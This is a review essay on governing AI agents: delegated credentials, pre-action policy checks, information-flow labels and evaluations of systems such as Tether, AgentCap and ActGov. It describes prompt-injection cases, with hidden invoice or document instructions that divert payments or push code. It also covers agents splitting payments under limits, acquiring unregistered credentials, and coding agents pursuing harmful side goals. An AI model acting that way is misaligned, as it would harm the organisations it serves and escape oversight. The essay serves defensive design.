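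The gap analysis also compares the requirements with ten kinds of mechanism, from sandboxes to signed records of delegation. Two authors rated the seventy combinations independently and initially disagreed on nine. Most requirements have at least one mechanism that covers them substantially within its own scope, but no mechanism was rated above "partial" for aggregation bounds. An agent that combines a calendar, locations and emails may work out a relationship that no single source reveals, and no mechanism in the review limits such combinations according to the original task.

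This requirement comes closest to outcome control because it concerns a combined result, but it covers only information. The other six concern authority, enforcement and records. None of the seven requires a comparison of the final state with what the task allowed. An organisation could meet them all and still renew the subscription if the delegation's stated purpose was broad enough.

### The case for and against centralising

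With a single policy, a company that lowers its payment limit from £5,000 to £2,000 edits one rule and can be fairly sure that the new limit applies wherever the control plane reaches. A single record helps when something goes wrong, because an agent's work may cross several systems whose logs do not share an identifier. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Strata sells identity software, so it benefits from a low figure.

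A central decision point is, however, a single point of failure. When it stops responding, every gateway has to refuse all calls or let them through unchecked. Microsoft's specification requires them to refuse, which is right for payments, but an agent that stops halfway through moving stock records between two systems may leave the records wrong in both. A mistake in the policy store also affects every agent at once.

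Each check also adds delay. Surapani and colleagues describe the delay at enforcement points only as low or moderate, and list fast checking of every call as an open problem. NVIDIA says OpenShell has minimal overhead on NVIDIA processors. A simple rule probably adds little delay compared with the seconds a model can take to respond, while a second model or a human approver adds much more.

Even with a central policy, some decisions can be made locally. Microsoft's runtime loads as a library inside each host, and OpenShell puts a supervisor beside each sandbox. Local decisions avoid a call to a remote server and can continue if the central service is down. However, even a well-written policy can fail if a host doesn't call the library at the right moments or report its state accurately.

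Agents that never register are harder to deal with. According to Microsoft's product page, the Agent 365 registry includes agents from its own AI platforms, agents that partners connect, and others that are synced or self-registered. A coding agent that an employee connects to the company's files with her own password may not belong to any of these groups. NHIMG's *Microsoft Agent 365 and the cross-environment AI agent control gap*, which draws on a blog post by the security vendor Entro, argues that governance within one vendor's products leaves blind spots elsewhere. The argument is sound, though Entro has a commercial interest in making it. A company can have important systems reject unregistered agents, but this works only if those systems can distinguish an agent from the employee whose password it uses.

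The supplier of a third-party agent controls its harness. The customer can limit the agent's credentials and record the calls that reach the customer's systems, but it cannot insert a check before the model runs. It also cannot find out which document prompted a call unless the supplier exposes that information. If the supplier does not, the central record contains the agent's requests without the reasons for them.

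Even suppliers that are willing to cooperate lack a common format for sharing information about agents. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) describes an agent's identity as the combination of its model, tools, permissions, spending limits and behavioural constraints. There is no mature standard for passing this description from the platform used to build the agent to the systems that run and govern it. There is also no standard message for a policy change, such as "this agent may no longer use this tool". Companies therefore have to write their own code to connect these systems, and a control plane tends to work best with agents from the same supplier.

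These objections apply more to relying on a central control plane than to having one. For a single organisation with one agent and a fixed set of tools, Surapani and colleagues put identity and runtime enforcement first, then audit, and leave the other requirements for later. It makes sense for a larger company to start with the systems where a wrong effect would do the most harm, such as payments, because a check there applies to both registered and unregistered agents.

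### Specifications, official guidance and adoption

The Agent Control Specification was in public preview in June 2026 as the policy layer of version 5.0 of the toolkit. Its code is open source, and Microsoft warned that details could change before general release. IBM and KPMG, which took part in a private preview, praise it on the project's page but give no measurements.

The Agent Control Standard, a different project also abbreviated ACS, reached version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026, according to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* by Pillar Security, a vendor that contributed to the standard. It is now part of the generative AI project at OWASP, a software-security organisation, according to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. The standard defines how agent platforms should expose points where a customer's policies can intervene, which a company needs when it uses a supplier's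 agent whose internals it cannot access.

Official guidance is less specific. NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 and published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, with comments due by 2 April. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that agents can have broad access and that their speed makes unexpected behaviour harder to detect. Singapore's framework for agentic AI lists traceability and auditability as requirements. The EU's AI Act requires event logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, which probably would not include an ordinary invoice agent. Surapani and colleagues stress that the Act does not prescribe an architecture for either.

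Most adoption figures come from companies that sell related products or research. In Cisco's survey, 85% of respondents were experimenting with agents and 5% had them in production. Cisco, which sells security for agents, says security is holding companies back, but the survey figures alone cannot establish the reason for the gap. Forrester polled 47 technology vendors in February 2026. Of these, 79% considered agent control planes a distinct product category, and 40% reported customers actively asking for one. The vendors were describing demand for products they make or might make, and Forrester sells research on the category.

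The more than 100 organisations that NVIDIA says are working with its platform are at different stages. Biometric Update lists SpaceXAI as a user and says Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, while SAP is still embedding OpenShell and Scale AI is working towards an integration.

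## Agent identity and delegated authority

A control plane can trace a payment to an agent only if the agent has its own identity, and many agents don't. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on public comments about agent identity, reports that people commonly give agents their personal or work credentials. This quickly gives an agent access to the data and applications it needs.

Suppose Helen in accounts lets the invoice agent use her login. The payment system records any payment made with that login as Helen's, whether she or the agent made it. If a payment turns out to be wrong, nobody can tell from the log which of them made it, and Helen could blame the agent for a payment she made herself. The log therefore doesn't provide non-repudiation, the assurance that a person cannot plausibly deny an action the records attribute to them. NIST points out that financial transactions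 and the sharing of health information depend on non-repudiation.

The shared login also makes a lower payment limit for agents ineffective, because the payment system cannot distinguish the agent's requests from Helen's. The agent can do everything Helen can do, and the company cannot disable its access without locking her out too. The same problems arise when an agent runs on Helen's laptop under her user account.

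Some companies make the opposite mistake and record only the agent. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes deployments in which agents authenticate with a fixed name and secret and call tools without passing on any information about the user. Those tools sometimes share one API key with broad access. An API key is a string that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can use it. The payment log would attribute every payment to the invoice agent, or to whoever held the key, and none to Helen.

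### Three credentials for one payment

A better design uses separate credentials for the running software, the task and the individual action. OpenAI warns that "a runtime credential is not task authority", so proving which agent is calling does not show what Helen asked it to do. The Coalition for Secure AI's *After RSAC 2026 the MCP Security Question Everyone Kept Asking* says an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments needs the full set of controls, including temporary identities and human approval of irreversible actions.

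The agent's own credential comes from a workload identity, which is an identity for a piece of running software. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives each agent exactly one identifier. The control plane's identity service issues a short-lived credential that ties this identifier to a cryptographic key. It can first check that the approved version of the agent is running on an approved server. The agent proves its identity by signing with the key, so a copy of the credential is useless without the key. The harness handles all of these credentials, and the language model must never have access to them, because an attacker could use prompt injection to extract them.

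When Helen asks the agent to pay the week's approved invoices, OpenAI's design creates a task token that ties the agent to Helen and to the purpose she set. A company can build this on the OAuth 2.0 standard for delegated access. Helen signs in to an authorisation server, which issues tokens, and approves the request there, so the agent never receives her password.

The harness then asks the authorisation server to exchange the task token for a credential that works only at the payment system. The server checks the agent's identity and the task before issuing it. OAuth Token Exchange, an IETF standard from 2020, defines this step. For the stationery invoice, the three credentials might contain these fields:

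| Field | Workload credential | Task token | Payment credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Invoice agent | Helen | Helen |
| Acting agent | Same as the subject | Invoice agent (`client_id`) | Invoice agent (`act`) |
| Audience (`aud`), the system that should accept it | Authorisation server | Authorisation server | Payment system |
| Permitted use | None | Pay approved invoices received this week | Create one payment of £1,840 for invoice 2207 |
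| Task number | None | 4417 | 4417 |
| Expiry | One hour | End of the working day | Five minutes |

The payment system can now apply both Helen's limits and the agent's to the same request. Kasselman and colleagues require the receiving system to use both identities in its decision.

The "permitted use" row takes more work than the others. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as `payments:create`, which has no room for an invoice number. The Rich Authorization Requests extension allows limits on particular resources or tool parameters. If a payment system consists of several internal services, passing the payment credential between them creates more chances for it to leak. Kasselman and colleagues suggest exchanging it again for a transaction token that includes details such as the amount. An attacker who found this token in a log could not use it to make a larger payment.

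Exchanging a token does not always reduce what it permits. According to slides from PyTorch Conference Europe (2026), Keycloak, a widely used identity server, ignores the requested scope by default during an exchange. The presenters had to write an extension that grants only the overlap between the requested and available scopes. A company should therefore inspect the tokens its server issues. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* puts the exchange in a proxy that intercepts requests before they reach the agent service, which at least gives the company one component to inspect.

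### Authority along a chain of agents

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents. Authority should not grow at any of these handovers, which is the attenuation requirement in Surapani and colleagues' review. Suppose the invoice agent uses a second agent to read invoice files:

| Principal | Authority |
|---|---|
| Helen | Read all invoices, pay approved ones up to £5,000 each, and edit supplier details |
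| Invoice agent | Read and pay the approved invoices received this week, up to £5,000 each |
| Document reader | Read the file for invoice 2207 |

If *A*(x) is the set of actions x may perform, then *A*(reader) ⊆ *A*(invoice agent) ⊆ *A*(Helen). The document reader's token has Helen as its subject. Its `act` field contains the reader, with the invoice agent nested inside as the previous actor. Ping Identity's *Identity for AI* describes the same nesting for a chain of two agents and an MCP server, where each exchange adds another `act` entry.

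If the invoice file contains hidden instructions to pay a different bank account, the document reader cannot follow them, because it has no authority to pay. It could still return the false account number to the invoice agent, which has that authority. Attenuation limits what a compromised agent can do directly but does not make its output reliable. The payment system should therefore take the account number from the supplier's record and ignore any number an agent provides.

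The chain is much less useful if it omits the original principal. Suppose the invoice agent calls the payment system only under its own identity, with enough authority to serve everybody in the department. A trainee who may view invoices but not pay them asks the agent to pay one, and the payment goes through. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Without Helen's identity in the requests, the payment system also cannot identify and stop her agents' work when she changes jobs.

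Forwarding Helen's original token to every service would preserve her name, but it would also let each service reuse the token elsewhere. Kasselman and colleagues advise against this and recommend exchanging the token for a new one at each step. If the next service belongs to another company, the agent obtains a grant from its own authorisation server, then presents it to the other company's server.

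Organisations that check credentials separately can miss an attack that affects many of them. In *AI Security*, a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, Kolhe (2026) cites the breach of Salesloft's Drift chat agent, in which stolen OAuth tokens exposed more than 700 companies in ten days. Each company could check that a token was valid, but the companies had no shared defence once an attacker held the tokens.

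### Revoking a credential

Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen credential even if nobody notices the theft. The payment credential above would expire after five minutes, although a program can make many payments in that time. The task token lasts all day, so the company also needs a way to cancel it.

Whether a cancellation takes effect immediately depends on how the receiving system checks tokens. If it only verifies the signature and expiry date, it may still accept a cancelled token. It can instead ask the authorisation server whether the token is still active, which adds a request. A third method is to notify the receiving system when a token or session is no longer valid, using a standard called the Shared Signals Framework. Kasselman and colleagues require systems that receive such a notice to discard any earlier decisions based on the token.

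OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority affected by an incident. Helen's company could cancel task 4417 and let the agent's other tasks continue. It would then have to check that the document reader's access had also ended, because cancelling a credential does not by itself stop work in progress.

### Standards for agent identity

The components of this design differ in maturity. SPIFFE, an established specification for workload identity, defines the identifiers and several kinds of credential. The IETF's WIMSE working group is developing a more general version. OAuth Token Exchange is a finished standard, but it does not specify how much authority each agent should receive.

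The draft by Kasselman and colleagues explains how to combine these components and introduces no new protocol. Its authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell identity products. The WIMSE group has adopted the work, and by 9 September 2026 a working-group draft had replaced the original, according to the IETF's record. It is still a work in progress, not an IETF standard.

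Under the original draft, if Helen clicks "yes" in the agent's own interface, her click does not count as authorisation until the authorisation server has issued a matching grant. Otherwise, a compromised agent could claim that she had approved. The draft acknowledges that the existing protocol for requesting approval through another channel does not fit well when an agent needs approval halfway through a task.

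NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out ideas for demonstrating existing standards with commercially available technology. NIST (2026) still called the project "potential" when it released this concept paper on 5 February. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a conference session planned for November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* now offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis.

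NIST's post names SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0 as suitable starting points for businesses and does not advise waiting for new standards. Consumer agents are harder to handle, because a shop or bank has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it apart from the customer.

Poor implementation is probably a more immediate problem than missing standards. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found that more than 40% exposed tools without authentication. It also tested 119 OAuth-enabled servers and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

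### Testing delegation when the model is compromised

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) cite that study but ask what would still go wrong if companies followed the specifications correctly. They require that an agent never exceed the authority delegated to it, even if an attacker controls everything the model produces. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product they say applies the same principles.

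They consider four attacks, in which an attacker tricks an authorised agent into misusing its authority, steals and reuses a token, makes an agent acquire extra permissions, or compromises a sub-agent that holds too much authority. They first built a simple agent system in which every agent shared one broad credential and the model decided which actions to allow. All four attacks succeeded, which was more or less guaranteed because the system had no check outside the model.

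Their review of existing frameworks is more informative. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a language model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorisation specification. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in limits on delegated authority, although none is presented as an authorisation system. MCP provided partial protection. Its tokens work only at the intended server, which checks them without relying on the model, but MCP does not require authority to shrink from one agent to the next (attenuation). A separate review by Surapani and colleagues reached the same conclusion about attenuation.

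I would put less weight on the individual ratings. One table in the paper gives MCP partial credit for key rotation and revocation but none for audit, while another gives it partial credit for audit but none for the other two. The finding that no existing standard meets all eight of the paper's requirements does not depend on these MCP ratings.

One proposal puts a broker between agents and tools. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the broker creates a short-lived token with no more authority than the delegating agent has and ties it to the receiving agent's workload identity. Every tool call passes through the broker, which checks the token without calling a model. Cancelling a token also cancels any tokens derived from it.

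The prototype is about 160 lines of Python. It blocked the four original attacks and 11 attacks on its own design, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Another test used 2,000 generated delegation scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with a shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

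The fall from 8,100 to 1.5 follows from the set-up, in which the sub-agents' tasks needed 1.5 actions on average and the broker allowed exactly those actions. The result is good evidence that the code enforces its rule as intended, but it does not show that anyone can write such precise rules for office work. The authors tested their own unreleased code without a live model and have not yet integrated it into the frameworks they reviewed.

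In another test, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use a stolen token. This does not contradict the paper's claim, which assumes that the identity service is secure, but it means that a mistake in issuing workload identities would undermine the broker's tokens too. The paper also claims to have blocked the confused deputy, but the broker blocks only actions beyond the delegated authority. An attacker could still persuade the agent to do something harmful within it.

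### Delegation as a graph

A token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, even if the user's permissions change. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, June 2026), a paper from Huawei, describes a system that stores delegation in a central graph instead. The graph records which people can access which resources, who has delegated to which agent, and where each agent is currently allowed to work. The system checks the current graph before each action.

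An agent *a* may use permission *r* on resource *o* only if there is a person *u* for whom three conditions hold:

- *u* has permission *r* on *o*;
- an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from *u* to *a*;
- *a* has an active session in a scope that covers *o*.

Ibrahim and Li prove that their system authorises an agent only if all three hold, given certain assumptions about how the company's existing access rules are structured. If somebody removes a delegation or it expires, the next check fails unless another valid chain remains, so nobody has to find every token that depended on it. Delegations can also carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement to stay on the company network. The model can be extended to limit how many times an agent may delegate further, or to require several people's approval.

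In one example, a developer, Alice, delegates to a Planner agent, which lets a DocReader agent view a design document and a Copilot agent change code. The document contains an instruction to push the repository's contents to production. This text may influence DocReader, but the system denies any attempt by DocReader to access the repository. Copilot can push code only under its own delegation. But if DocReader repeats the instruction in its summary and Planner believes it, Planner might issue that delegation, and all three conditions would hold.

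The three conditions also don't require attenuation, where each agent has less authority than the one before it. The difference between DocReader's access and Copilot's has to come from the scopes and conditions on their delegations, and Ibrahim and Li let each organisation define which scopes are narrower than others. The proof is still valuable because it guarantees that access originates with an authorised person.

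In tests on artificial versions of Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,200 users and nearly 790,000 recorded relations, the system's median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every case. Average times were up to 2.2 times those of the same versions without agents, because some checks in the larger versions were much slower. These figures suggest that checking the graph is fast enough for a company to do it before every payment. The tests did not include real agents or attacks, and the design assumes one central authority that all the agents can reach.

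### Accounts and credentials acquired during the work

Both designs govern authority that a company has granted, but an agent can also acquire new authority while it works. Suppose the invoice agent cannot find an invoice, so it registers on the supplier's website to download it and receives an account and an API key. Neither appears in the company's registry, and both still work after the company revokes the agent's workload identity. NIST also warns that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

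Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that authorising a purchase does not settle what the agent may do with what it bought. In their example, a task allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The order and payment are correct, but the provider returns an administrator credential with access to outside networks. The transaction record could be identical for a harmless machine, so checking the transaction alone cannot detect the difference.

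Spending limits also fail when resources are free. An agent whose task allows only one worker might use four aliases to obtain four free ones. Refunds create another problem, because a provider can return the money for a service without disabling the service's credential, which leaves the agent with the extra authority.

Zhu and Wang divide an acquisition into six steps: propose, reserve, dispatch, quarantine, resolve and activate. The first three cover the request, any money or other resources set aside for it, and the call to the provider. A broker then stores whatever the provider returns in a vault that the agent cannot access. It checks the provider's records to determine what the resource can do, and compares this with the task's limits. If the resource passes, the agent receives a reference, but never the underlying credential. The reference works only through the broker, so the broker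 can check each later use.

The reference model accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further 18 cases, a tool call could start a software container. Both legitimate cases completed, and none of the 16 unsafe cases caused an unauthorised start request. The researchers designed these cases themselves, so the results do not measure how often the system would make mistakes with unfamiliar services.

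The guarantees also assume that every acquisition passes through the broker and that the provider's evidence is authentic and complete. Large cloud providers may be able to supply this evidence, but a small supplier's website probably won't describe everything its API key can do, in which case the broker would have to leave the key in quarantine. For an invoice agent, it would often be simpler to prohibit new accounts and ask Helen to obtain the missing invoice.

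### A renewal with valid credentials

Suppose the company has adopted all of these measures and the agent tries to renew the document-signing subscription. The records show that the invoice agent attempted the payment on Helen's behalf, under task 4417. If the company notices the attempt in time, it can cancel that task without disabling Helen's login.

Scope depends on what the company put in the task token. If the token lists the week's approved invoices by number, the authorisation server can refuse to issue a payment credential for the renewal, but a token that allows any payment of up to £5,000 to an approved vendor would permit the renewal.

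Either way, no system has determined whether the renewal serves the task Helen set. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the task into access limits before the agent requests access, but how to do this is outside the scope of their draft.

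## Checking policy before an action runs

Credentials and task tokens set an agent's limits before the work starts, but the agent chooses its tool calls one at a time. Pre-action authorisation checks each call once its details are known and before it runs. The gateway holds the call while the policy decision point gathers context, such as the vendor's status and the payments already made that day, and returns "allow", "deny" or "escalate" (refer to a person).

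### The authorisation function

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, defines the check as a function, for a specification called the Open Agent Passport:

`authorise(T, P, Π) → (D, L)`

*T* is the tool call, with its name, parameters and context. *P* is the agent's passport, a signed credential that lists its capabilities and limits. Π is a policy pack, a set of rules for one kind of operation, such as refunds. The function returns a decision *D* and a signed log entry *L*. It must have five properties:

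| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Determinism | The same inputs always produce the same decision, so no language model takes part in the evaluation |
| Completeness | Every valid input produces a decision |
| Fail-closed | An invalid, expired or suspended passport, or a missing policy, produces "deny" |
| Non-bypassability | The call cannot run unless the decision is "allow" |
| Auditability | Every decision produces a signed log entry |

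The published algorithm denies a call if the passport is inactive or doesn't list the operation, or if no policy covers the operation. It then checks the rules in turn and denies the call if any rule matches. The rules contain only comparisons and list look-ups, so the evaluation always finishes. If the passport requires approval, a call that passes the rules goes to a person for approval. As written, this requirement applies to the whole passport, so it would escalate small payments as well as large ones. The reference software does not include escalation yet, so companies have to build it themselves.

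Four of the properties follow from the algorithm, but non-bypassability depends on the harness calling the function every time, which Uchibeke states as an assumption.

The median check took 53 milliseconds on a cloud service, excluding the network trip, and 174 milliseconds on a local machine, where each check had to start a separate Python process. Either delay is small compared with a payment that takes a second or more.

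The paper's best-known result comes from a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a restrictive one. The restrictive policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, so it would have blocked legitimate transfers too. The contest is therefore decent evidence that people can talk a model into a transfer, but little evidence about whether a usable policy can block bad transfers while allowing legitimate ones. Uchibeke founded the company that runs the contest and develops the software.

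### A payment rule in Cedar

A policy language lets a company write such rules separately from the agent's code. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, is one example. Suppose the company's American office lets the invoice agent pay approved vendors up to $5,000 at a time. In Cedar, the rule might look like this:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
    action == Action::"CreatePayment",
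    resource
)
when {
    resource.approvedVendor &&
    context.amount <= 5000
};
```

The first three lines inside the brackets name the agent, the operation and the resource, which here is the vendor's account. The `when` clause adds the conditions. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so it blocks a payment of $5,001 even without a rule that forbids it.

### Three payments to one vendor

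The office also has a limit of $10,000 a day for each vendor. On Tuesday the agent proposes three payments of $4,000 to the same vendor:

| Payment | Within $5,000? | Vendor's total for the day | Within $10,000? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $4,000 | Yes | Allow |
| 2 | Yes | $8,000 | Yes | Allow |
| 3 | Yes | $12,000 | No | Deny or escalate |

Each payment passes the Cedar rule above, and only the running total reveals the problem. This can happen without an attack. The agent may have three genuine invoices, or it may have failed to pay a single $12,000 bill and found that smaller payments go through. Escalation is probably better here, since a person can look at the invoices.

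Uchibeke acknowledges that the Open Agent Passport evaluates each call independently and would miss payments split across several calls. The paper's sample passport lists a daily cap of $25,000, but the algorithm has no running total to compare with it. A draft of the next version adds totals over a moving time window.

Cedar also evaluates each request in isolation, but the software that calls it can supply the total:

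```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"CreatePayment",
    resource
)
when {
    context.paidToVendorToday + context.amount > 10000
};
```

A `forbid` rule overrides any `permit` rule, so this one stops the third payment. Keeping `paidToVendorToday` correct takes more work than writing the rule. If a payment times out, the total should include it until the bank confirms that it failed. If the total resets at midnight, the agent could pay $8,000 just before midnight and $8,000 just after. A moving 24-hour window would stop the second payment.

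### Policies that take the path as input

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, generalise the running total. They call the sequence of steps that an agent takes on a task its execution path, and define a policy as a function of four inputs:

`π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]`

*A* is the agent, including registered facts such as its owner and purpose. *P* is the path so far (in the earlier function, it was a passport), and *s\** is the proposed next action with its input. Σ is state shared by all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. For the daily limit, it returns 1 if today's payments to the vendor plus the proposed amount exceed $10,000, and 0 otherwise.

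The path *P* is enough if one agent makes all three payments in one task. If two agents pay the same vendor, neither agent's path contains the other's payments, so the total has to be in Σ. The decision point can avoid rereading every earlier step by updating a few values as each step finishes, such as the total paid and the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read.

A check against a shared total can fail when two agents act at once. Suppose the vendor has received $4,000 and two agents each propose another $4,000 at the same moment. Each check reads the total as $4,000, calculates a new total of $8,000 and allows the payment, so the real total reaches $12,000. To prevent this, the system has to check the total and reserve the new amount in one indivisible step, then release the reservation if the payment fails. Kaptein and colleagues describe a product from Kyvvu, the company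 where two of them work, in which updates to the shared state take time to reach every check. They accept that it may miss violations when many agents act at once.

Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path, the details of the action and the shared state. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list of allowed actions and 1 if it is not. This is why the permission check passed both steps of the customer export.

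A prompt isn't a case of the function, although the paper's abstract describes it as one. A standing instruction such as "never pay a vendor more than $10,000 a day" makes the model less likely to propose the third payment, but no software checks the call against that instruction when it arrives. If the model miscounts, or follows an instruction hidden in an invoice, the payment goes ahead. Instructions are still useful because an agent that rarely proposes forbidden payments wastes less time on denials.

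Probabilities are harder to use than yes-or-no limits. Kaptein and colleagues combine the results of several policies as

`v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)`

and read *v* as the probability that the action violates at least one of them. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined value of about 0.40, so an action that no single policy would block may be stopped by the set. The formula is also correct only if the violations are independent, which related policies about the same data rarely are. Kyvvu's product treats the values as ratings of severity, since nobody has enough labelled records to turn them into reliable probabilities. For payment limits, a plain 0 or 1 avoids all this.

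The paper reports no experiments, so its contribution is a clear account of which information each kind of rule requires.

### Controlling where data may go

A running total can track money but not data, which changes form as an agent copies and combines it. Information-flow control attaches a label to data and restricts where data with that label may go. A copy inherits the original's label, and a file made from several sources gets a label at least as strict as each source's label.

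Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example with a coding agent. The agent may read a company's confidential server inventory, and it may upload a harmless status report to an outside website:

| Step | Action | Report's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | Allow |
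| 3 | Upload the report again | Sensitive | Deny |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so a rule based only on the command must treat them the same way. Tether's rule allows an upload only if `label(source) ⊑ Public`, where `⊑` means "is no more restricted than". If the agent first copies the inventory through five temporary files, each copy keeps the label, so the rule still works.

A rule about past events can also catch this, but less easily. Dogwood extends Cedar with conditions on past tool calls. Sistla and colleagues show that a Dogwood rule can link one copy to a later upload, but that each extra intermediate file needs another pattern. By default, the rule covers at most the previous 24 hours. A broader rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent had read the inventory, but it would also block harmless reports.

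Labels could also block the customer export while still letting the agent send a customer her own record, which the simple sequence rule could not do. If each label names the customers whose data a file contains, the system can let a file leave the company only when its label names one customer and the file is going to her address. A file of 4,000 records would have 4,000 names on its label, so the system would block it.

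Data that passes through the model is harder to track. Once an agent has read a confidential file, any text it writes might contain something from that file. Tether therefore labels the agent's working context as well, and applies that label to whatever the agent writes. This cautious approach sometimes blocks actions unnecessarily. For example, a command that searches every file on a disk also opens the secret ones. Even if the search finds nothing in them, Tether blocks later actions as if the agent had read the secrets.

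Labels can also protect a payment from false information coming in. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (*AGENTCAP*, 2026) built AgentCap, a layer around MCP tools that lets a policy's author mark certain arguments as protected. AgentCap denies a payment to a bank account number that appears only in untrusted text, such as the body of an email, but allows it if the number also appears in the user's request or a trusted record. This targets the false account number that a compromised document reader could pass to the invoice agent.

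### What AgentCap, Tether and ActGov check

AgentCap issues a separate signed token for each approved call. In its banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance, and its trust score must be at least 0.8. The call must also declare an approved purpose, such as `pay_bill`. The model declares this purpose, whereas in *Bounded Agents* the person who starts the session does. An agent renewing the document-signing subscription could therefore pass the purpose check by declaring that it was paying a bill.

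Tether handles agents that run shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text. A command that starts a Python script could read any file or contact any server. Tether runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. It records the program's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of action, including reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits all the actions, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both. This is close to checking predicted changes of state, except that Tether runs the command to find out what would change.

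*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each proposed tool call into a fixed set of facts, such as whether the task permits the tool and whether an approval is outstanding. Ordinary software works out the facts that depend on structured data. A language model fills in those that require reading text, such as the origin of an argument, by choosing from a fixed list of values. The system then applies fixed rules to decide whether the call may run. Some rules limit the agent to the tools and resources for its task, some prohibit certain actions in every task, and others require a condition, such as approval when the target is uncertain.

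### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

The three evaluations use different benchmarks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. AgentDyn also tests it, but in longer tasks where the agent has to follow some legitimate instructions from third parties. MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena contain recorded runs of coding agents, some of which pursue a harmful goal alongside their assigned work. Arrows in the table go from the result with no defence to the result with the system under test.

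| System and test | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActGov, AgentDojo, four models | 3.1–6.9% → 0% | 65–88% completed → 61–76% | Called low, with no figure |
| ActGov, AgentDyn, four models | 3.6–11.1% → 0.4–0.7% | 47–77% completed → 43–67% | As above |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 3.1 points fewer completed | Under 0.2 ms for each check |
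| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 7.2 points fewer completed | As above |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 11.7 points fewer completed | As above |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 5.9 points fewer completed | As above |
| Tether, MonitoringBenchHonest | 0 of 199 | 2.3% of harmless runs blocked | No figure, but tracing slowed the experiments |
| Tether, LinuxArena | 0 of 145 | 5.0% of harmless runs blocked | As above |

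Attack success rates fall sharply in nearly every row, which convinces me that a check outside the model can stop most of these attacks. The rows can't be used to rank the systems, though. On AgentDojo, attacks against unprotected models succeeded 33–46% of the time in AgentCap's tests but 3–7% in ActGov's, which used other models and a different selection of cases.

Completed tasks matter as much as blocked attacks, because a system that denies every action also stops every attack. Zhang and colleagues ran two earlier defences, CaMeL and ACE, on AgentDyn, and both stopped every attack but completed no tasks. On AgentDojo, ActGov reduced task completion by 4 to 14 percentage points while removing attacks that had succeeded at most 6.9% of the time. That tradeoff is poor for an agent that drafts meeting notes, but it may be good for one that makes payments, because one diverted transfer can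 cost more than many unfinished tasks.

Some of the attacks that still succeeded against AgentCap with GPT-4o aimed only to make the agent write a particular text, which a check on tool calls does not cover. Others used an argument that the policy had not protected, or a value from a field that it had not labelled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, so they could not measure how much the rates vary between runs.

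Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could record and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether the code an agent writes into a file it is allowed to edit is harmful. Because they replayed recorded runs, an agent could not try another method after a denial, so the number of blocked runs only roughly indicates how many tasks would fail.

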